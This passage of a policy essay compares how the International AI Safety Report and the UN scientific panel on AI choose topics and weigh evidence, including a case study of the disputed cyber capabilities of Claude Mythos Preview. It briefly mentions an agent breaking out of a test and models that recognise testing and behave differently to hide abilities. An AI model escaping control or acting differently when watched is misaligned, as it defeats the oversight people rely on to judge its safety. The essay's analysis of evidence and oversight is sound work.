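Both products are within the UN Panel's broad mandate, but the Panel still has to find room for each finding. It writes that there is growing evidence that badly designed or badly tested AI can contribute to discriminatory outcomes, and one of the three references it cites for this is a study of hiring algorithms. It says nothing more about hiring software, so a labour ministry would learn that the problem exists but not how common it is or what reduces it.

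Biological and chemical threats raise a different difficulty because the same knowledge can serve a terrorist or an army. The UN Panel divides the subject by user. It discusses private actors, and says that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, though the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It treats malicious uses that concern the military domain as outside its mandate, which is faithful to the resolution's reference to AI "for military purposes".

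Some evidence applies to both private actors and state weapons programmes. A test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus measures what the model can do, so the result is relevant whether the novice belongs to a cult or has just joined a government weapons programme. The Panel can report such a test as evidence about private actors, but it can't assess what the same model might do for a state that already has laboratories and trained staff, even though that state might cause more harm. Groups that work for a state without belonging to its armed forces are even harder to classify. The Safety Report doesn't make this distinction for biological and chemical risks, and it also discusses cyberattacks by groups associated with states.

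Scope also depends on the definition of "AI". The UN Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and argues that governments will repeat the omission in their policies. Salvaggio traces a gradual shift toward this omission in official definitions since 2019.

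The objection has some force for legislation, since lawmakers often copy definitions, but it describes the Panel's findings less well. Salvaggio acknowledges one passage in which the Panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. In others, the Panel notes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable".

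### Whether the narrowing was justified

The UN Panel's brief treatment of many topics is a fair reason to prefer a narrower report. Its members had about three months to cover science, health, education, agriculture, the economy, security, the environment, human rights, culture and governance, and they gave many topics only a bullet point or two. They state that they didn't aim to consider every opportunity and risk. The Safety Report team had more time and covered fewer topics, so each section of the 2026 edition could cover recent developments, challenges for policymakers and gaps in the evidence. Adding back six topics at that level of detail would have required more specialists and reviewers, and probably more time.

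The dates weaken the argument from duplication. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, before the UN Panel existed. The Panel had no members until the month the edition came out, and it published nothing until July 2026. The 2025 Safety Report had used evidence from before 5 December 2024, so for about 19 months new research on AI and privacy or on AI and the environment had no dedicated place in either assessment. Bengio's team could reasonably expect the gap to close, since governments had agreed in 2024 to set up a panel, but it couldn't know which subjects the members would choose.

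The UN Panel's first thematic brief is about loss of control, even though the Safety Report already covers that subject. The Panel had a good reason for the overlap, because the incident that prompted the brief happened after the Safety Report came out.

Some overlap between reports is also useful. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If an agent broke out of a test and engineers then shut it down, the incident could meet the second definition but not the first. A government with only one of the reports might not realise that whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition.

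The main objection to narrowing is that an official with time for only one report may assume that whatever it leaves out doesn't matter much. That is a guess about how officials read, but the layout of the 2026 edition makes the mistake easy. Its executive summary defines emerging risks and states that the report focuses on them, but doesn't mention that bias and the environment have been dropped. A footnote two pages earlier, in a section about the report itself, gives that information. Someone who remembered the 2025 section on bias might conclude that the problem had become less serious, although the 2024 interim report had described it as well evidenced and unsolved.

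Research may suffer as well. A topic without a section has no list of evidence gaps for a funding agency to consult.

A report can also mention an excluded topic for a different reason. The 2026 summary describes energy as a possible bottleneck for AI progress, but doesn't explain how AI's demand for electricity might affect the climate. One more sentence in the summary, naming the dropped topics and referring readers to the 2025 edition, would have met much of this objection with almost no loss of depth.

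### Whether the UN report covers the dropped topics

The two topics that the footnote doesn't name have received the most coverage. The UN Panel devotes a section to the concentration of AI development in a few firms and countries. It reports, for example, that a single provider holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI. Another section covers the AI divide and includes an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

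The Panel's coverage of bias is uneven. It says several times that AI can discriminate, and lists children, women and racial minorities among those affected, but gives little detail on how this happens or how to prevent it. Its coverage of language is much better. It gives examples of mistranslation and notes that developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The interim Safety Report had treated this kind of underrepresentation together with bias, so part of what that section covered now appears in the Panel's discussion of language.

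On privacy, the Panel warns about surveillance of whole populations and about AI companions that collect intimate information. It says twice, in almost the same words, that AI encourages the collection and reuse of data, but mentions only in passing that models may memorise and leak sensitive data. The older report would still be more useful to a data protection authority, because Bengio explained in 2024 that researchers could extract personal information from a model's training data with specially designed inputs, and the 2025 edition had a section on technical methods for protecting privacy.

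The 2025 edition covered the environment in eleven pages, while the UN report covers it in one substantial bullet point and an entry in the list of evidence gaps. The Panel mentions energy, water, greenhouse gases, minerals and electronic waste, and says that the global South bears a disproportionate share of the effects, but gives no quantities. It says firm figures are hard to obtain because there are no standard ways to measure and report these effects from chip manufacture to disposal.

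The Panel says little about copyright. It mentions legal clarity on copyrighted training data as one of the conditions that attract private investment, and later asks how copyright and other legal frameworks can adapt to models that change every week. It doesn't discuss the writers and artists whose work developers use. Bengio had described their position in 2024 and pointed out that unclear law discourages developers from disclosing their training data.

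The Panel can still fill these gaps in its 2027 report or in thematic briefs. In July 2026 it named the environment first among the subjects it had in mind for briefs, followed by child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It named space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets as further possibilities. The list is open-ended but does not include bias, privacy or copyright.

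## Which sources count as evidence

Once a topic is within a report's scope, the authors have to decide which documents about it to trust. The interim Safety Report listed six criteria for a high-quality source: originality, engagement with earlier research, fair discussion of objections, clear methods, stated limitations and influence.

The 2025 edition lists the same six in nearly the same words, but Bengio calls them indicators instead of criteria. An indicator is a sign of quality rather than a requirement, so a source could lack one and still be good enough. Neither edition specifies how many indicators a source needs.

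In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues drop the list and describe their evidence only as "a broad range of scientific, technical, and socioeconomic evidence". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its report reflects "the best available evidence" but doesn't define "best". In its account of how it worked, the Panel gives no criteria and doesn't explain how members chose or checked their sources.

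### Three documents and six criteria

Peer-reviewed experiments, which other specialists check before a journal publishes them, are the easiest sources to judge. The UN Panel cites one that the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in *Science* in 2023. They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half finished about 40% faster, and their work got higher marks. Noy and Zhang explained their methods and acknowledged that the tasks needed no knowledge of a particular workplace, and their paper has had a large influence on later research. It meets all six criteria, but its results are for the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the criteria don't cover whether a result is still current.

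The 2026 Safety Report also cites a preprint, a paper released before peer review. A team at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, posted it in November 2025 to introduce UpBench, a test of AI agents on real freelance jobs. The test is new, and readers can judge how well the team explained its methods and limitations, although no referee had assessed them. Like the invented Nairobi paper, the preprint was too recent at the cut-off date to have influenced anyone. If the report's writers had insisted on all six criteria, they would have had to leave out one of their newest sources on AI at work.

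The third document, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, is also in the 2026 list. It is original and influential because only OpenAI could report all its own tests of the model before release. It does less well on the other criteria, since a company describing its own product has little reason to raise its critics' best objections, and outsiders can't repeat a test if the questions are private. Yet without system cards, the Safety Report would have very little evidence about how developers test new models.

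The influence criterion causes the most trouble because it can favor papers from well-known groups over equally good ones. Suppose two equally good papers come out on the same day. One is from a famous laboratory and gains 20 citations a month, and the other is from an unknown group and gains 2. If the threshold for influence is 50 citations, the first paper qualifies after two and a half months and the second after 25 months. By then an annual report would have gone through two more editions, and the model in the second paper might no longer be on sale. The criterion also reinforces itself, because a citation in the Safety Report makes a paper better known before the next edition.

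There is a case for judging a paper partly by how many specialists have used it. Assessment authors can't check every calculation in over a thousand sources, and specialists who use a paper have a chance to find its mistakes. This is a better reason to trust an old paper than to reject a new one, which specialists may not have had time to use.

Some sources could never meet most of the six criteria. The 2026 list includes a Reuters story about Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in a year, and a story like that doesn't need to engage with the scientific literature. The standard has to depend on what a source is used to support. For example, a system card is good evidence of which tests a company says it ran, but weaker evidence that the model is safe.

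### Peer review and grey literature

The Safety Report would lose much of its evidence on AI capabilities if it admitted only peer-reviewed work. Entries 140 to 227 in the 2026 reference list are mostly about this topic. Of these 88 entries, 26 name a journal or a conference's proceedings. The other 62, or 70%, are grey literature, meaning documents published outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Most are preprints, and the rest include company announcements and reports by research institutes. Eleven come from a single research group, Epoch AI, so sources that are independent of the AI companies do not always add much variety.

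Some of the preprints have since passed peer review, but waiting for review has a drawback too, because findings can go out of date. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, posted its research on the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The UN Panel's list includes both this post and the peer-reviewed version, which it dates to 2026. The Panel says the length of such tasks has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow 3.3 to 8 times during a one-year wait (2^(12/7) to 2^(12/4)). The peer-reviewed figures would be more reliable, but they would describe agents that can only do tasks about a third to an eighth as long as the newest ones can.

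Other evidence may never reach a journal. The Panel cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic described how attackers had used its AI in a spying campaign. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to its model, which university researchers had no access to.

Climate scientists have faced a milder version of this problem. The IPCC's procedures (2018) include an annex on the use of literature that requires authors to give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, industry and research institutions if they take extra responsibility for checking them. The annex generally rules out newspapers and magazines, and always rules out blogs, social media and broadcasts. The IPCC has also briefed lead authors on using sources from outside peer-reviewed journals.

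The IPCC learned from a mistake in its 2007 assessment, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by WWF, the conservation charity, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. That year, a review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, recommended that the IPCC give clearer guidance on grey literature and visibly mark such sources in its reports.

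If the International AI Safety Report followed the IPCC's rules, it would have to drop METR's blog posts. METR could publish the same text as a formal report, so banning blogs seems a poor way to judge quality. The IPCC's requirement to check grey literature would be more useful, but it would mean much more work for AI assessments, where grey literature can be most of the evidence.

### The asterisk in the Safety Report

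The Safety Report instead marks sources by who wrote them. An asterisk on a reference number means either that an AI company published the work, or that the work is a preprint and at least half of its authors work for a for-profit AI company. The asterisk also appears in the main text, so readers can see it without turning to the reference list. Bengio had already adopted this convention in 2024.

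In the 2026 list, 31 of the first 39 entries have an asterisk. Most of these support a table of example models, and the main source on a product is usually the company that makes it. Among entries 140 to 227, 27 of 88 (31%) have one. These two groups cover only 127 of the 1,451 entries, and neither comes mainly from the chapters on risks, so the share in the whole list could be quite different. The section on cyberattacks probably has more asterisks, because companies hold much of the data on misuse, and the section on jobs probably has fewer, because economists can use public statistics.

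The UN Panel puts no such mark on entries 12 to 17 of its list, which are all documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both assessments cite GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. The Safety Report marks it with an asterisk but the UN report doesn't, so a reader of the UN report who doesn't recognise the researchers' names can't tell that a company produced it.

The asterisk doesn't mark all research with company ties. A preprint with four company employees among its eight authors gets one, but a preprint with three among seven doesn't, even if an employee led the research. A peer-reviewed paper gets one only if a company published it. For example, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 conference paper mostly by Anthropic staff, is unmarked. Peer review may have caught errors in the paper, but Anthropic still had an interest in its subject.

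A source marked with an asterisk can also be critical of the AI industry. In one such source, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers mainly from the AI company Cohere criticised a popular public ranking of chatbots. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Cohere competes with those companies, so it had an interest in the result, but a reader who discounted every marked source as promotion would misjudge this paper.

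### Expert selection and systematic review

Readers also can't tell from an asterisk what the authors left out. Systematic reviewers address this by publishing their selection rules. A team studying whether AI companions make people lonelier, for example, would first register a plan that names the databases, the exact search words and the rules for including a study, such as a minimum of 50 participants. Two people would then screen every search result separately and settle their disagreements. For each study they kept, they would fill in the same form, a step called coding, with entries for the country, the participants' ages, the length of the study and who paid for it. Their report would state how many studies they had rejected and why.

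When experts choose the papers for an assessment, readers can't tell whether they rejected a missing paper or never saw it. Experts are likely to know the work of their colleagues and of famous laboratories best, and they may remember striking results more easily than dull ones.

A standard systematic review would miss much of the evidence about new models, because academic databases seldom include system cards or incident reports. Systematic reviews are also slow, and reviewers following a protocol about loneliness won't find a harm that nobody thought to search for. An expert who hears about such a harm can include it the same week. Assessments could reasonably use systematic reviews for narrow questions with many studies, such as those about AI tutoring, and rely on expert selection where the evidence is new or scattered.

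Researchers can also check expert selection afterwards. Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A topography of climate change research*, compared the IPCC's references with more than 400,000 publications on climate change. They used topic modelling, in which software groups words that often occur together in abstracts into topics. Researchers can then divide a topic's share of the references by its share of the whole literature. If a topic made up 4% of the literature but 1% of the references, it would be under-represented, with a ratio of 0.25.

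Callaghan and colleagues found that recent IPCC reports over-represented the social sciences, relative to their share of the climate literature, and under-represented technical knowledge about solutions, especially in agriculture and engineering. The finding about social science was surprising because critics had often accused the IPCC of neglecting it. The problem may be how little social science there is in climate research as a whole, according to the University of Leeds' *New map grapples with rapid growth of climate change literature*. If so, governments that want more social science in the reports should fund more social science research on climate, since asking IPCC authors to select different studies would achieve little.

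The same method would work on the Safety Report's 1,451 references, with two cautions. Callaghan's team took its baseline from Web of Science, which covers mostly academic journals and conference papers and would miss many of the preprints and company documents that matter in AI. An assessment written for governments should also over-represent research that could change their decisions, so a ratio of 1 isn't the right target for every topic.

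### The tilt towards English and rich countries

The Panel's evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking settings. The Panel acknowledges the same bias towards advanced economies in economic studies. Economists also concentrate on digital tasks that are easy to measure. The Panel warns that policies based on their research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

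Relying on evidence from other countries can lead a government to overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI. The International Monetary Fund found that jobs in emerging and developing economies are less exposed to AI, so a ministry there that relied on American data might expect too much disruption. On safety, a government is more likely to underestimate the harm. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It adds that safeguards may not fit local habits, and gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages.

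Even studies from poorer countries may not fill the gap. The Panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, but its evidence of better outcomes comes from later studies in Kenya, where similar support was in English. A health ministry therefore doesn't learn whether the translated version improves outcomes.

The reference lists have a similar tilt toward English. In the first 87 and last 40 entries of the UN list, only two titles are in another language. Both are in Russian and announce a company's own models. In the 2026 Safety Report, references 157 to 166 are all about how AI performs across languages, cultures and regions, so its writers clearly looked for research on the problem. But they can find research in English about other languages more easily than research written in those languages.

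Some of this imbalance is beyond an author's control because nobody can cite a study that doesn't exist, but the source criteria can make it worse. A researcher in Nairobi whose university can't afford many journal subscriptions will find it harder to engage comprehensively with the literature, and a paper in Swahili has fewer potential readers to influence. Bengio's team and the UN Panel could reduce the imbalance by searching in more languages and stating which countries the evidence for each major finding comes from. The Panel identifies the countries when it contrasts American and Danish data on jobs.

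### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

One passage in the UN report raises most of these problems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, or weaknesses an attacker could use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By 20 May early fears about the model looked overstated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

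The Panel describes these events in a two-page box on dangerous cyber capabilities, which gives five examples of what such models had done. The models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video. They also turned known flaws in Linux into working attacks, helped find flaws in the Firefox browser, and scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities.

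Only the Firefox example has a reference, to a blog post by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had access to the model through Glasswing. The introduction to the box cites Anthropic's own announcement, and a third reference, near the end, concerns biological and other threats. The box doesn't mention any doubts about the model. The Panel reports a 1,000% surge in the discovery of Firefox flaws, but the figures it gives, 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, amount to an increase of between 1,310% and 2,015%.

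Critics soon pointed out that the Panel had warned that developers largely design the tests of their own models. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the Panel can't call this a structural weakness and then rely on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it corrects for the problem. They want the Panel to publish its method of assessing evidence. Their wider complaint, that the Panel's claims rest on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence, is less fair to some sources. One of their examples is the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete, but the research behind it came from METR, which doesn't sell AI models.

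*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, is harsher. It describes the box as a closed circle of three self-interested documents, two from Anthropic and one from Mozilla, with nothing later than the launch on 7 April. Two of these details are wrong, because one of the Anthropic documents supports a different passage, 23 pages earlier, and Mozilla's post dates from May. But the main complaint is correct, since every source for the model's achievements had a stake in the project.

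By then there was better evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. On 11 June, almost three weeks before the UN report came out, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence it could find.

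The reviewers assessed finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them, two skills that people often confuse. For exploitation, they combined about fifteen tests into a single index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This helps explain why outsiders had disagreed. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, another OpenAI model, was as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI points out that some comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

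The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

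| What the UN Panel says | Its source | Other public evidence by June 2026 | How well the claim holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models found very old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg | None beside the claim | AISLE, a start-up, said small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised | The finds were real, but earlier models might have made some of them |
| Advanced models drove a surge in Firefox fixes | Mozilla | Epoch AI found similar rises elsewhere, along with higher spending | The rise was real, but its cause is partly unclear |
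| A model turned known Linux flaws into reliable attacks | None beside the claim | Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation | Well supported |
| Models scored 83.1% on CyberGym | None beside the claim | Epoch AI considered the test almost too easy to separate the best models | Plausible, but a poor guide to how far ahead the model was |

The writer at flyingpenguin overstates this evidence by saying that AISLE disproved the OpenBSD example. AISLE's result weakens any suggestion that only the most advanced models could find such flaws. But recognising an already publicised flaw is easier than discovering it, and this one had gone unnoticed for 27 years. AISLE also sells AI security services, so its claims need outside checking as much as Anthropic's do.

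Even Epoch AI took several test scores from the companies' system cards. However, much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests, only one of which was Anthropic's own. The Panel's overall message about growing cyber capabilities was therefore mostly right, but its readers couldn't tell that from the sources it gave.

flyingpenguin proposes that UN assessments exclude any claim about a model's capabilities without evidence from someone other than the vendor. This would protect governments from marketing, but it would also exclude early warnings about models that outsiders can't yet test, which may be the ones governments most need to hear about.

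Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, handled a similar case more carefully in the 2025 Safety Report. OpenAI announced striking results for its o3 model after the writers had finished their work. In a separate note, Bengio named OpenAI as the source, called the results early, and said there was no public information about what the model could do in the real world. The UN Panel could similarly have written "Anthropic reports that" before its examples. It could also have added that outside tests confirmed a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that the gain in finding them remained uncertain.

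## When weak evidence of a severe risk belongs in a report

For some of the worst harms that AI might cause, the best available evidence comes from careful, honest papers that show only that something alarming happened once in a laboratory. Assessors have to decide whether to include such a risk when the space could go to a smaller harm with better evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective or even harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

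The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term but describes the problem differently. It says governments need evidence to make important decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. This description covers the risk of waiting but barely addresses the risk of acting too early, so a minister who read only the UN report might take the dilemma as an argument for speed. The Panel also calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", after listing ways to get better evidence, such as more realistic tests, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and tracking systems after release.

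Whether to wait depends partly on when the harm might occur. One government in the testing-rule example expected to lose $20 million without the rule (a 0.10 chance of a $200 million accident). Adopting the rule at once costs it $15 million. The study has a 0.2 chance of showing that the rule is needed and a 0.8 chance of cutting the expected loss to $10 million. The expected cost of waiting for the study is therefore 0.2 × $15 million + 0.8 × $10 million = $11 million, as long as no accident can happen before the study is finished.

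Suppose instead that half the risk falls before the study is finished. The government then faces an expected loss of 10 while it waits and 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 afterwards. The total is 17, so it should act at once. If f is the share of the risk that falls before the study is finished, the total for waiting is 20f + 3 + 8(1 − f), or 11 + 12f. That equals 15, the total for acting at once, when f is one third. With the same evidence, the government should therefore wait for a study only if less than a third of the risk falls before it is finished.

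### Whether to focus on what scientists understand least

In the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use the dilemma to justify concentrating on emerging risks. They write that it is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. A report should concentrate on the topics where policymakers most need help.
2. Policymakers most need help where the evidence dilemma is sharpest.
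3. The dilemma is sharpest where scientific understanding is thinnest.
4. Scientific understanding is thinnest for risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

A report should therefore concentrate on risks at the frontier.

The policymakers who most need help may not be the ones an assessment can help most. An assessment summarises existing studies, so it contains the least information about the risks that are least understood. If the literature on a risk only narrows its probability to between 0.02 and 0.25, a regulator whose estimate was already 0.10 may well keep that estimate and do nothing new. Still, an official who has heard confident claims from companies and campaigners may benefit from learning that nobody knows how likely the risk is, and a list of evidence gaps can guide research funding.

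One objection to the second premise is that help may be worth more where the evidence is strong and governments have failed to act on it. Suppose research has firmly established that the probability of the $100 million accident is 0.30, but the regulator still believes it is 0.10. Correcting that mistake leads the regulator to spend $15 million on the rule and avoid an expected loss of $30 million, a gain of $15 million. Bengio's team could reply that governments often know about a well-documented harm and fail to act because of cost, law or political opposition, which another summary of the evidence won't remove. This is a good reply where it is true, but it doesn't apply to officials who haven't seen the evidence or don't know which remedies work.

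The third premise leaves out how bad the harm could be. Scientists may know very little about how chatbots affect people's handwriting, but a government can wait for better evidence. The dilemma is serious only if the harm could also be severe, hard to reverse and likely to occur before good evidence is available. Bengio's team seems to have this in mind, since the summary describes the more uncertain emerging risks as ones that "could be severe if they materialise".

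The fourth premise is only partly true. The team itself reports that there is now robust evidence about two of the emerging risks it covers, AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Understanding is also thin on some topics it dropped, including AI's environmental effects. On bias, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group. The same model may still show subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with different people, and these are harder to measure.

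Evidence about the frontier is thin because the systems are new or the harm hasn't happened, whereas evidence about data centres is thin largely because companies don't report the figures in a standard form. A government could fix the second problem with a reporting rule, so a chapter on data centres would be useful even if it only showed a ministry which figures were missing and recommended nothing. The argument for reporting severe risks on weak evidence is a good reason to include some poorly understood risks, but a weak reason to drop others. The wish to leave broader topics to the UN Panel is a better reason to drop them.

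### Whether thin evidence means a small risk

Many people treat a lack of evidence for a severe risk as a reason not to regulate it. Casper and colleagues quote several members of the US Congress who opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

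Finding no evidence of a danger is more reassuring when the search was likely to detect it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and testers look for it and find nothing. If their test had an 80% chance of revealing the ability, the probability that the model has it falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. If the test had only a 10% chance of revealing it, the probability falls only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.90), or about 9%. A test is less likely to reveal the ability if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

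A good safety record can mislead in the same way. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, because the estimates mean little without past data to calibrate them. But the same lack of data prevents anyone from showing that the risk is small.

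A reasonable minimum for including a severe risk is that someone has described how an AI capability would lead to the harm, and that researchers have observed at least one of the steps. The sceptics are right that it isn't enough for nobody to have ruled the risk out, because that is also true of invented disasters. The risk that AI will help someone make biological weapons meets this minimum. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can already provide expert-level laboratory instructions, though it is unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would still hinder an attacker.

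### How much evidence is enough

Scientists face a version of this decision whenever they accept a claim. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

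The costs of a false alarm and a missed danger determine how much evidence is enough. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real. Treating the danger as real is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). For the original regulator, a false alarm wastes 15 on an unnecessary rule, and a missed danger costs 85, which is the 100 from the accident minus the 15 saved by not making the rule. The threshold is 15/(15 + 85) = 0.15, as before. For the government that puts the accident at 200, it is 15/(15 + 185) = 0.075. An estimate of 0.10 is therefore enough evidence for this government to treat the danger as real, but not for the original regulator, even though they agree on the facts.

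AI companies have already taken precautions without proof of danger. In 2025, several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Presumably they judged that wrongly blocking some biology students is much less serious than helping a terrorist.

Such judgements start long before an assessor reads the results. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces them through studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to regulation. Pathologists have examined its slides of female rats' livers at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the third examination, in 1990. The seven pathologists could not readily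 agree, so they voted, and four votes counted as a consensus. Maine then relaxed its regulation.

Dioxins will look safer if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, and more dangerous if the pathologist calls them all cancerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but at the two higher doses the pathologists could recognise the treated rats by other signs of liver damage.

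The study also had only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, the researchers would expect half an extra case, which no statistical test could detect. Larger groups would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

Someone testing whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus has to decide, for example, whether to count instructions that are right except for one step. Assessors can't regrade the answers, but they can tell readers how many people took part and how the graders treated borderline cases. A minister learns much less from a finding of "no significant effect" if the study was too small to detect one.

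### Whether hedging solves the problem

The best-known defence of value-free advice is that scientists don't have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) agrees that they would have to weigh the consequences of error if policymakers needed a yes or no. But it argues that scientists can instead give a range, state their assumptions, or say only that an outcome is possible given what they know. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic", and let elected governments decide how much risk to accept.

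Rudner had anticipated a simpler form of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability of a hypothesis is p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and could be wrong about that. In a 2009 book, Douglas similarly argues that scientists still have to judge whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that this is true of some statements of uncertainty but not all. If a probability is too doubtful, scientists can give a range, and if the range is too doubtful, they can say "we have not been able to refute" the hypothesis.

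Betz seems to be right about a single sentence. An assessor who writes that AI might help a novice make a biological weapon runs almost no risk of saying something false. But thousands of sentences about AI are equally safe to write, and a three-page summary has room for very few.

Suppose the summary has room for only one more finding. One candidate is a type of fraud that will almost certainly cost $50 million. The other is a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02, so its expected cost is between $10 million and $200 million. The assessor can honestly state every uncertainty about both and still not know which to include. The choice depends on how much weight the assessor gives to the upper end of that range, with more weight favoring the catastrophe. Betz wanted to leave that decision to governments, but a government that reads only the summary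 won't see the finding that was left out.

Betz could reply that value-free science never required value-free choices of topic, since he says in a footnote that using values to settle research questions doesn't undermine the ideal. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, also describes the ideal as allowing non-scientific values in the choice of topics but not in the assessment of evidence. This preserves the ideal, but gives assessors no guidance on the choice that matters most here, which is which risks to report. Choosing topics and assessing evidence are also hard to separate in an assessment. When authors leave a risk out of the summary because the evidence is "too thin", they are doing both at the same time.

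*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* objects that a hedged claim is only as neutral as the evidence behind it, and that the IPCC makes little use of grey literature. AI assessments use a lot of it, but their writers still choose which documents to trust.

In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) gives a more practical answer. Carrier accepts that advisers need values to decide which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant, but thinks society has the right to choose those values. Advisers should therefore state them as separate premises without endorsing them. An AI assessment could do this in one sentence, such as "we gave more space to harms that could kill many people, even where the evidence is weak". A government with other priorities would then know what to look for elsewhere.

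### Models, laboratory studies and theory

The 2026 edition names three kinds of evidence on which scientists rely when a risk has little or no real-world record.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling exercises | Four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 | What follows from stated assumptions, and which assumptions matter most | Whether the assumptions are true |
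| Laboratory studies under controlled conditions | Experiments in which AI-generated content changed people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content | That an effect can happen, and what causes it | How often it happens in ordinary life |
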